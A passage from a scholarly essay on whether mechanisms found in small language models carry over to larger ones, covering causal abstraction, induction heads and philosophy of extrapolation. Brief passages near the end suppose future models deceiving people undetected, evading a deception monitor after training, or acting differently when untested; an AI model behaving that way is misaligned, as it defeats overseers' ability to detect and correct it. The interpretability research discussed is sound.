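These findings mean that a small loss in performance after ablation is poor evidence that a component doesn't matter, though a large loss is still evidence that it does. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by also measuring the component's direct effect and how later components respond to the ablation.

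Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to error when later components compensate for an ablation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token in both a small model and a large one. When the head is ablated, later components restore 0.3 in the large model and nothing in the small one. Ablation therefore lowers the score by 0.2 in the large model and 0.5 in the small one. Someone who looked only at these drops might conclude that the large model had mostly stopped using the head, although the head does the same job in both models.

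### Do hidden differences appear when conditions change?

The crabs, the BERT runs and the state-tracking networks suggest that systems which behave alike in familiar conditions have hidden differences that show up when conditions change. If this is generally true, scores on familiar tests are an unreliable basis for predicting how a stronger AI system will behave.

The evidence for such a general pattern is suggestive but limited. Researchers often choose unusual conditions because they expect problems there. McCoy and colleagues, for example, built their test around shortcuts that earlier models were likely to have learned. Even so, the BERT runs differed greatly on only one of the test's main categories. The modular-addition networks use different algorithms, but there are no unfamiliar sums on which their answers could differ, so different mechanisms don't always produce observable differences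 in behavior.

Systems with the same mechanism can also behave differently. The crabs' circuits contain the same types of cell, but differences in the strength of connections or conductances may be enough to make one circuit fail at a lower temperature than another. Two language models could likewise contain the same circuit but begin to fail at different lengths.

A fairer test would start with many networks that have the same scores and sort them by mechanism, using only internal evidence. Someone who didn't know the groups would then choose new conditions to test the networks in. If mechanisms help predict behavior in new conditions, networks in the same group should fail in more similar ways than networks in different groups. Li and colleagues came closest to this test, because they sorted networks by internal evidence before comparing their mistakes. But they changed only the length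 of the lists, whereas people will give a more capable model problems that differ from the old ones in many ways at once.

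## When two systems share a mechanism

Anyone who sorts networks by mechanism has to decide how alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers around circles, combine two positions and read off the answer. They share a mechanism at that level of detail but not at a finer one, because the Clock network adds angles and the Pizza network finds a midpoint.

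Both sides of the dispute over projection therefore need to specify how much detail counts.

### Describing minds and brains at the same level

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argued that multiple realizability looks common because philosophers use a broad criterion to count psychological states as the same and a fine one to count brain states as different. An earlier conference version (Bechtel and Mundale, 1997) discusses hunger in humans and octopuses. If hunger is just whatever state makes an animal look for food, both species have it. But they eat different things and look for them in different ways. A description of hunger that included those facts would count the two species' psychological states as different, as well as their brain states, while a loose description of both mind and brain might count neither as different. When mind and brain are described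 at the same level of detail, one kind of mental state tends to match one kind of brain state.

Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists already work as though brains have a lot in common. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the brain's cortex in 1909, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Researchers who scan brains average the results from many people, and the averages show patterns, which they wouldn't if every brain worked differently.

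*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that this is the wrong sort of evidence because many of these brain areas are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. It argues that the relevant evidence comes from homoplasious traits, which are alike without having been inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, language models in one family usually have similar designs and training data, so finding a mechanism throughout the family is weaker evidence that another developer's model has it.

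The Clock and Pizza networks fit Bechtel and Mundale's argument well. Both get every sum right, but the scores that determine their answers differ. A description of behavior that included those scores would distinguish the networks, just as a detailed description of their mechanisms does.

Still, this doesn't show that multiple realization is an illusion. Describing behavior in more detail can often reveal some difference to match a difference in mechanism. Whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Bechtel and Mundale accept. Two networks that behave differently only on long runs of one letter are the same for a forecaster who only wants to know whether a larger model will copy a paragraph, but different for one who wants to know how copying will fail.

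### Which variables to use

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that Woodward's account of causation doesn't settle how much detail to include, because the account allows almost any variable with at least two possible values.

Franklin-Hall's main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". Woodward tries to justify this preference by requiring a cause to be proportional to its effect, so that changes in one go with changes in the other. Franklin-Hall replies that a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" also meets this requirement, since changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, just as changing it from red to some other color does.

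A defender of Woodward could add that the variable should cover every circumstance that would make the pigeon peck or not peck. This requirement rules out "scarlet or cyan", but it also makes "red" a worse choice than a list such as "a red target, food, a tickle on the chin or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum", and scientists don't give explanations like that.

Requiring stability seems to help, because the long list depends on more background conditions. For example, a red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is light, and food may do so only if air carries its smell. But someone could add these conditions to the variable until it covered every complete situation in which the pigeon would peck. The variable's relation to pecking would then be as stable as a law of physics, yet it would explain very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

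A similar trick would make any two copying models share a mechanism. We could define a variable that records whether the parts a model needs for copying are intact. Intervening on this variable would change copying in every model that copies, whether it used induction heads or built-in counters. The relation would hold across all these models because it leaves out how any of them works. So anyone who claims that a causal relation holds in both a small and a large model also needs to justify the choice of variables.

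Franklin-Hall considers restricting variables to "natural" properties, or choosing them according to human interests, such as which ones we can manipulate. Human interests seem more useful for making predictions about AI systems, because researchers need variables that they can identify in both models and that are relevant to the behavior they want to predict.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

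Suppose researchers find that the second head in layer 4 of a model does some job. They have almost no reason to expect the second head in layer 4 of another model to do it, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks what part of such a finding could carry over. He proposes five "axes" along which circuits in different models might correspond, each with its own form of claim:

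| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | All these models have heads that do X. |
| Developmental | When they form | Heads that do X form after 2 billion tokens of training in all these models. |
| Positional | Where they are | Heads that do X are halfway through the layers in all these models. |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | Heads that do X are in the layer just after heads that do Y in all these models. |
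| Configurational | The geometry of their parameters or activity | Heads that do X occupy the same region of the space of possible parameters in all these models. |

Trott thinks that a shared function is probably the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Correspondence on other axes would make the claim more convincing. Distinguishing the axes is useful because evidence of correspondence on one doesn't establish it on the others. For example, two models might both have heads that do X, but in different layers.

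Trott considers induction heads promising on most of the axes, but he experimented on a simpler component, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. The earlier head in the copying circuit does this. He examined 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). The nine models of each size were trained from different random seeds, so they started with different parameters.

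He gave the models English stories at 16 points in their training. For each head, he calculated the average share of its attention that went from a token to the one before it. A head that gave the preceding token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention at three positions would score 0.8.

In models of every size, heads with high scores began to appear at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their highest scores. In larger models, these heads appeared somewhat earlier, their scores rose more steeply, and the best heads reached higher scores.

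The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Positions agreed little across model sizes, although the middle layers showed some tendency to score highest.

These results give reason to expect that a somewhat larger Pythia model would develop such heads at about the same time or slightly earlier, but they don't let us predict which layer the heads would appear in. They are much weaker evidence about models with other designs or training data. Trott chose a simple component and closely related models because findings that didn't carry over even there would be unlikely to carry over in harder cases.

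The study also measured only where heads attend. Trott didn't ablate the heads or otherwise test how they affect the model's predictions, and he calls his measure "purely behavioral" in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Two heads could both attend to the preceding token while later layers used the information differently. So the experiment didn't test the functional axis, which he considers the most important.

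### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of function. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on a step and on its matching part produces corresponding results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it does so in two steps:

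S = a + b

output = S + c

The researcher also thinks that a certain group of units holds S. To test this, they use two inputs:

1. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm has S = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the input (4, 5, 7), it has S = 9.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) again but sets S to 9. It now outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. They do the same in the network. They run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity of the chosen units with their activity on (4, 5, 7).

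If the units hold a + b, the network should now output 12. If it instead adds b and c first and the units hold that sum, the replacement brings in 5 + 7 = 12, and the network outputs 1 + 12 = 13. The two ways of adding give the same output on every ordinary sum but different outputs under this intervention.

Researchers call the replacement an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and calculate the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm describes the network exactly if this share is 100 percent, and approximately if it is lower.

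This suggests that we can treat two networks as sharing a mechanism, at the level of detail of a given algorithm, if that algorithm passes the test in both. An algorithm with more steps would allow a finer comparison.

The standard has gaps, though. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can pass in the same network. A network may spread the value of S over many units that also carry other information. Researchers then have to use a mathematical map to separate S from the other information in a layer's activity, and they usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

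Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without that restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, the assumptions are that a layer's activity still reveals which input the network received, and that changing this activity can produce any output. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's steps itself, even if the network never carries them out.

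They also tested this on untrained language models, whose parameters were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Untrained models can't do this, yet with complicated maps the interchange interventions agreed with the algorithm 100 percent of the time.

This is Franklin-Hall's problem in a technical form, since people who can define variables however they like can find the same mechanism everywhere. But a match can still be informative. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A match through a simple map is therefore better evidence that the network itself carries out the steps. Researchers comparing two models should use equally simple maps for both, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple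 a map has to be.

### Comparing models without describing their algorithms

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm, which is hard for complicated tasks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an interpretation (a high-level account of how they do a task) without first specifying that interpretation. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

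Their test, called Congruity, has three steps:

1. Find components that each model doesn't need for the task, and alter or disable them to make variants of the model. The variants should still do the task in the same way.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure how well a linear formula can convert the internal activity of one into that of another.
3. Check whether the first model's two variants are closer to each other than to the second model's variant. Then repeat the comparison with the two models' roles reversed.

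If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be closest to its own relative only about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s comparisons in which the relative was at least as close,

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 100 rounds, a score of s = 100 gives a Congruity of 1, s = 120 gives 0.8, and s = 200 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that relied on counting or finding duplicates, and produced 100 networks for each, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between those and the other two. So the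 test also picked up degrees of similarity, which is useful because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

Sun and Toneva then tested how GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters name who received the drink. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of different sizes used one kind of circuit for this task and GPT-2 models used another. The congruity scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

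Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers could interpret the Pythia model with 160 million parameters instead of the one with 2.8 billion. This is good evidence that a mechanism can persist in a model of the same family that is more than 17 times larger. Researchers still have to look inside the larger model, because the test requires data on its internal activity and a list of components it doesn't use for the task.

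The test still requires researchers to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva explain that this level depends entirely on how researchers make the variants. If they changed very little, the variants would be nearly identical, and even a model with the same algorithm could look different by comparison. Larger changes would make more models count as the same.

### What a coarser description costs

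Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. An interpretation could specify a circuit completely, so that only that circuit implements it, or it could state only a model's outputs, so that every circuit producing those outputs implements it. Interpretations closer to the second extreme fit more systems and reveal less about each one.

The descriptions of copying in this table run from coarse to fine:

| Description | Which systems fit it | What it adds to the predictions |
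|---|---|---|
| The model continues repeated text. | Any model that copies | It will continue ordinary repetition. |
| It finds matching earlier text and copies what came next. | Models that match content, but not Guo and colleagues' counting network | It will have trouble with long runs of one letter. |
| One head records the preceding token, and a head in a later layer uses the record. | Models with this pair of heads | Ablating either head will harm copying, unless other parts compensate. |
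| The model has exactly these parameters. | One model | Its exact probabilities for any text |

Every system that fits one of the lower rows also fits the rows above it, so a coarser description is at least as likely to be true of a larger model. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent confident that a larger model will copy by matching content, and 60 percent confident that it will do so with this pair of heads. The forecaster should be less confident in the prediction about ablation, which depends on the second claim, than in the prediction about long runs of one letter, which depends only on the first.

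A description can leave out some details without making predictions worse. For example, a head's number within its layer doesn't help us predict how the model will copy. The best description for projection would keep only the details on which the prediction depends. However, a detail that makes no difference in a small model might make one in a larger model, so researchers can't always tell from the small model which details to keep.

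This trade-off limits what each side can infer. People who project from mechanisms sometimes show that two models share a mechanism on a coarse description, but that doesn't justify predictions that depend on finer details. Curt Tigges and colleagues, whom Sun and Toneva cite, found that circuits in larger Pythia models needed more components even when the interpretation stayed the same. A researcher who knew the small model's circuit might correctly predict the steps by which the larger model chooses a name, but would probably underestimate how many attention heads it uses.

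People who appeal to multiple realizability can make the opposite mistake. Showing that two circuits have different numbers of heads, or heads in different layers, doesn't undermine a prediction that requires both models only to carry out the same steps.

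## How to tell that a stronger system shares the mechanism

Sun and Toneva could compare Pythia and GPT-2 models because they had data on the internal activity of both. Researchers often want to draw conclusions about a system they can't examine so closely, a problem medicine has faced for much longer than AI research has. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because it would be wrong to test them on people, so they can't repeat the experiment on people to check that the results carry over.

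### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, set three conditions an animal must meet before researchers can use it to test claims about humans. The animal and humans must share certain causal properties, those properties must be causes or effects of the property researchers want to project, and the two species must not differ in any other way that matters causally.

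LaFollette and Shanks argued that researchers tend to take the last condition for granted because animals' organs do the same jobs as ours. Cats, rats, pigs and humans can all make the chemical phenol easier to excrete by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans process 80 percent of it with sulphate and 12 percent with glucuronic acid, while rats process 45 and 40 percent. Pigs are poor at using sulphate, and cats are poor at using glucuronic acid. LaFollette and Shanks call it the "modeller's functional fallacy" to infer similar mechanisms from a shared function, or even to think them probable on that basis. Closely related species can differ too. In tests for chemically induced cancers, rats and mice gave the same result for only 70 percent of substances.

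To check the last condition, researchers need to know how the relevant causes work in humans. But if they knew enough to be sure that humans respond to a chemical as rats do, they would not need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book and explains why two obvious responses are inadequate. One is simple induction, which assumes that the target resembles the study system unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This rule makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two systems, since people who know little about them won't know of any differences. The other response is to treat each finding as a hypothesis and test it on the target. That is good advice when such a test is possible, but researchers often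 use a study system because they can't test the target.

### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. A mechanism has stages, so researchers can compare two systems at some stages without knowing the whole mechanism in both:

1. They trace the mechanism in the study system from cause to effect.
2. They use what they know about related systems to pick out the stages where the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion.
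3. They compare the two systems at those stages.
4. If they can't observe one of those stages in the target, they compare a later stage that any important difference would have to affect. The best choice is a bottleneck, a stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass.

Steel's example is aflatoxins, which mold produces. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that these populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer. It therefore mattered whether humans were more like rats or mice.

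Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the most common aflatoxin. In the first phase of metabolism, all three convert it into the same product. In the second phase, mice are extremely effective at making that product harmless, but rats and humans are not. In rats, the product binds to DNA in liver cells, which then have unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells exposed in the laboratory had the same kind of mutations. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model, although nobody had followed the process from exposure to tumor in a human.

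Trott notes that living rats had substantially less aflatoxin bound to their DNA than human cells in a dish did, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in humans. He adds that a skeptic would also want to see rat cells in a dish, since the difference could have come from comparing cells in a dish with cells in a living animal.

Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, points out that in this method a later stage reveals an earlier difference only if no other causal path bypasses the earlier stage and the two systems don't differ in anything else that affects the later stage. Researchers also assume that the systems are alike at every stage they decide not to compare, which amounts to the simple induction that Steel rejected. The method still improves on simple induction, because researchers make that assumption only where they have some reason to expect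 similarity.

### Four problems from medicine

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, are more critical. Their first objection is that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete. One of their examples is a group of drugs that were supposed to reduce sudden deaths among heart attack survivors by suppressing extra heartbeats. But in a randomized trial, 4.5 percent of the patients who took either of two such drugs died of irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 percent of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. Comparing stages can't guard against this kind of mistake, because researchers can only compare the stages they know about.

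Another problem is that researchers usually discover mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratory conditions, and findings made there may generalize no better than the results of clinical trials. In the laboratory, St. John's wort increases the activity of certain enzymes that break down many steroids, yet a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the levels of some of those steroids in patients. Howick and colleagues also argue that mechanisms can behave irregularly. For example, drugs that prevent epileptic seizures sometimes cause them.

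Their fourth objection is that Steel does not escape the circle. They say that researchers in the aflatoxin case established the similarities between rats and humans by studying humans, which made studying rats redundant. This seems to go too far. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that one of the key studies used only samples of human blood and recorded no clinical outcomes. Such a study can show how human cells process aflatoxin, but not that this leads to a tumor. The experimental evidence for that link came from animals.

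Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the circle as a matter of degree, which fits this case better. He asks how much the conclusion, or people's confidence in it, would change without the evidence from the study system. The more researchers have to learn about the target before they can extrapolate, the less the original study contributes, and if it contributes nothing, they are no longer extrapolating.

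Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can lessen the problem of extrapolation but that nothing can entirely solve it. Such knowledge is often most useful as a warning. The drug benoxaprofen was effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks down the drug, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors could have suspected the danger in advance.

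### Explaining a known effect and predicting an unknown one

The aflatoxin case was easier than many others because people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer. Researchers only needed to find out whether the exposure was responsible. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target.

Suppose a program hands out free insecticide-treated bed nets, and malaria declines. Officials want to know whether the same program would work in a region where nobody has ever had such a net. The answer depends partly on whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. Existing data from the region can't show which they would do, because no household has had a net to use. Officials could find out by handing out nets, but then they would be running the program instead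 of extrapolating.

Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism instead. Researchers could expose mosquitoes from the region to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a free net, though residents might mispredict their own behavior or have reasons to mislead. Neither source of evidence would be enough by itself to predict how far malaria would decline, so the results of the original program would still matter.

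People ask both kinds of question about AI systems. To attribute a known effect, a researcher who sees a large model copy text might ask whether induction heads are responsible. Others try to predict an unknown effect, such as whether future models will deceive people once they can do so without getting caught.

### Adjusting for known differences

Sometimes researchers know how the target differs from the study system and can correct for it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible, and they call an effect transportable if it is. In the simplest case the formula is

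P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks probabilities in the target, and do(x) means that someone sets a variable to x instead of just observing that value. The letter z stands for a group within the population. To find the probability of outcome y in the target, researchers multiply the probability they measured in each group of the study population by that group's share of the target population, then add up the results.

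Suppose (the numbers are invented) that researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests. It then refuses 80 percent of harmful requests in English and 20 percent of those in other languages. In their test set, half the requests are in English, so the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

After the model's release, 90 percent of the harmful requests are in English. The researchers can predict the new rate without repeating the experiment:

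0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

This works because the same model answers, so the rate within each language should stay the same as long as the requests in each language are otherwise like those in the test.

Now suppose developers replace the model with a larger one that refuses requests by a different mechanism. When researchers make what seems to be the same alteration, the larger model refuses 30 percent of the English requests and 90 percent of the others. The true rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, but the formula still gives 0.74 because it uses the old model's rates.

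| Case | Share of requests in English | Formula | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, test requests | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Old model, requests after release | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| New model, requests after release | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The last row is the case of multiple realizability. The formula corrects for differences in the mix of groups, but not for differences in the rule that produces the outcome within each group.

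Pearl and Bareinboim's method makes this assumption visible. As Weinberger explains, researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If they mark the outcome, they can transport the effect only when data from the target already determine it, in which case they don't need to extrapolate. Weinberger notes that the strongest assumptions concern the variables left unmarked. Researchers who leave the outcome unmarked assume that the target produces it in the same way as the study system, which is the disputed step in the argument for projecting from mechanisms.

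Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common certain features are, how strongly one thing affects another, and which things affect each other at all. Reweighting deals only with the first. For example, extra teaching might help students in one place but lower their performance in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. A forecaster who adjusted only for the number of students getting extra teaching would move the prediction in the wrong direction.

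Weinberger argues that we need to know something about the size of an effect even to predict its direction alone, which Steel suggests as a safer option. If a cause raises an outcome by 0.3 in the study population, we can conclude that it also raises the outcome in the target only if we know that the effect there isn't smaller by 0.3 or more.

### Stating what a claim about a circuit covers

It is hard to say whether the claim "this circuit does the copying" is transportable, because it doesn't specify what anyone would measure in the new model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to make such claims more precise by stating three things:

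- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question.
- The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that researchers would make in order to measure that quantity.
- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart.

Refusals illustrate the problem. If activity in one layer predicts whether a model will refuse, researchers can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer causes it. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the intervention works under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

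In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence justified. The result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

For the copying circuit, the estimand could be the average drop in the probability of the correct token when researchers ablate the heads that score highest on the repeated-sequence test. The intervention class would specify what replaces the heads' output. Other researchers could then measure the same quantity in a larger model and compare the results directly.

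Stating the equivalence class also shows which predictions are risky. To extrapolate, a researcher doesn't need to know which explanation in the class is correct, as long as they all lead to the same prediction about the larger model. But the two formulas for "exclusive or" that fitted Méloux and colleagues' network support different predictions about the parts of a larger network.

Joshi and colleagues also apply the idea of transportability to model editing, in which researchers alter a model to change what it says about a fact. An edit can fail when someone rephrases the question. They suggest finding out whether researchers could use the conditions for transport to predict which prompts an edit will work on. Those predictions would cover new prompts for the same model, as in the second row of the table above. To extend a finding to a different model, researchers also need evidence that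 the new model shares the mechanism.

### A larger model that researchers can open

When the larger model exists and researchers can access its internal activity, they can compare stages as in the aflatoxin case. For copying, the stages are the steps of the copying circuit. In a somewhat larger Pythia model, it would make sense to concentrate on what later layers do with the record of the preceding token, since Trott's experiments covered only the earlier step.

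Steel's shortcut of checking a late stage is risky in language models. It works only if earlier differences show up later, but later layers often compensate for changes in earlier ones. Two models could look alike at a late stage despite important earlier differences. The last stage is the output, and comparing outputs shows only that both models copy.

Researchers also have an advantage over toxicologists because they can give an existing model repeated text and see what it does, without extrapolating. Extrapolation is more useful for conditions they can't reproduce in a test, such as those in which a model has no sign that anyone is testing it.

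Sun and Toneva's test can also save work. If it indicates that two models share an interpretation, researchers can work out that interpretation from the smaller model. This is a practical way out of the extrapolator's circle, because the test requires some knowledge of the larger model but much less than a full explanation of it.

If outsiders can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, they must look for outward signs of the mechanism. Khosrowi describes process tracing as a search for distinctive marks that should be present if the mechanism is operating, and preferably only then. Trouble with long runs of one letter is a mark of copying by matching, but rounding could also cause it.

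### A model that nobody has built

If the target doesn't exist yet, researchers have no stages to compare. They are worse off than the officials with the bed nets, who could at least talk to residents and catch mosquitoes.

Researchers can still study parts of the developers' plan. For example, if the developers plan to use a new way of encoding position, researchers can train small models with it and check whether the copying circuit still forms. Once the large model starts training, they can examine early versions of it. Each check removes one difference between the systems they have studied and the one they want to know about.

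Developers may also change the target by acting on what researchers have learned. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Most villagers benefited at first, but the fields now had to be harvested quickly, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring laborers, and poor villagers earned less. Even an accurate account of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to what happened afterwards.

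If researchers find a pattern of activity that accompanies deception in one model, and developers train the next model not to produce it, the training might remove the deception, or it might favor a network that deceives in some other way. In the second case, researchers who looked for the old pattern could wrongly conclude that the new model was honest.

Even if developers change only the size of the model, researchers have to rely on simple induction to get from the largest model they have examined to the next one. How far they can trust that induction depends on how consistently the mechanism has appeared so far.

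## Induction heads from small models to large ones

Researchers have looked for induction heads in models of many sizes, so one projection from small models can be checked. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Olsson and colleagues had good causal evidence for their suggestion in small models but not in large ones.

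### The circuit on five tokens

Suppose a model has read the tokens "blue", "lamp", "seven", "fish" and "blue". If the text is repeating itself, the next token is "lamp".

How strongly an attention head attends from one position to another depends on two lists of numbers. The query comes from the current position, and the key comes from the position that the head might attend to. The better they match, the more attention that position gets. In the copying circuit, the keys come from the earlier head's records:

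1. The earlier head has recorded "blue" at position 2, alongside the token "lamp".
2. At position 5, the induction head's query represents the current token, "blue", and matches the key at position 2.
3. The induction head therefore raises the probability of "lamp".

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Matches the query "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | blue | yes |
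| 3 | seven | lamp | no |
| 4 | fish | seven | no |
| 5 | blue | fish | no |

A head turns matching scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the match at position 2 scores 4 and the other four positions score 0. Position 2 then gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 4) = 54.6/58.6, or 93 percent of the attention. In a text of 500 tokens with one match, the same score would give it only about 10 percent. The matching score therefore has to be higher for the circuit to copy well in long texts.

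Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head, based on positions. At position 5, the earlier head finds the previous "blue" at position 1 and records that position. The induction head then adds one to the recorded position and attends to position 2. Their own models couldn't work this way because they didn't store positions in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer.

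Both versions attend to the same place and copy the same token. But if a researcher erases what the earlier head wrote at position 2, the version that matches records should stop copying. The version that uses positions should keep copying, because its record is at position 5.

### The evidence in 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and examined saved copies of each from different points in training. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which compares a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th to measure how much better it predicts later tokens.

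In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the later position. The ordinary one-layer models, which cannot contain the two-layer circuit, never developed induction heads and never learned much from context.

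The models' predictions also changed in ways that the circuit would explain. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The formation of induction heads and the rise in in-context learning might share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the models' design. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion, so that a single head could match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the rise in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it sooner.

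The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablations in small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Ordinary models also have layers that process each position separately. In small models of this kind, ablations showed that induction heads contributed to in-context learning, but it was harder to say how much, because some of it could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer.

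"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines whether a copying mechanism could explain more than copying. Some heads in its 13-billion-parameter model passed the usual test on repeated random tokens but also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

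Olsson and colleagues argued that the circuit could produce such behavior by matching abstract features instead of exact tokens. This is plausible, but they couldn't reverse-engineer these heads, and a few examples aren't enough to determine what share of in-context learning such heads perform.

They rated their own evidence like this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models, ordinary | Large models |
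|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### The step to large models

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" extrapolates from small models to large ones in its sixth and last argument, which it rates only as "analogy". All the models with more than one layer went through the same abrupt change, gained about the same amount of in-context learning and formed induction heads. The paper argues that if the mechanism were different in large models, it would have to change at some size, and it would be unclear why none of the measurements showed that change.

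They also cautioned that large models often behave very differently from small ones. The alternative they found most compelling was that other mechanisms might form during the same abrupt change. Induction heads depend on composition, in which a head in one layer uses what a head in an earlier layer wrote. Once a model learns to combine heads this way, it could do so for other purposes too. Larger models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so above some size these might together contribute more than induction heads do.

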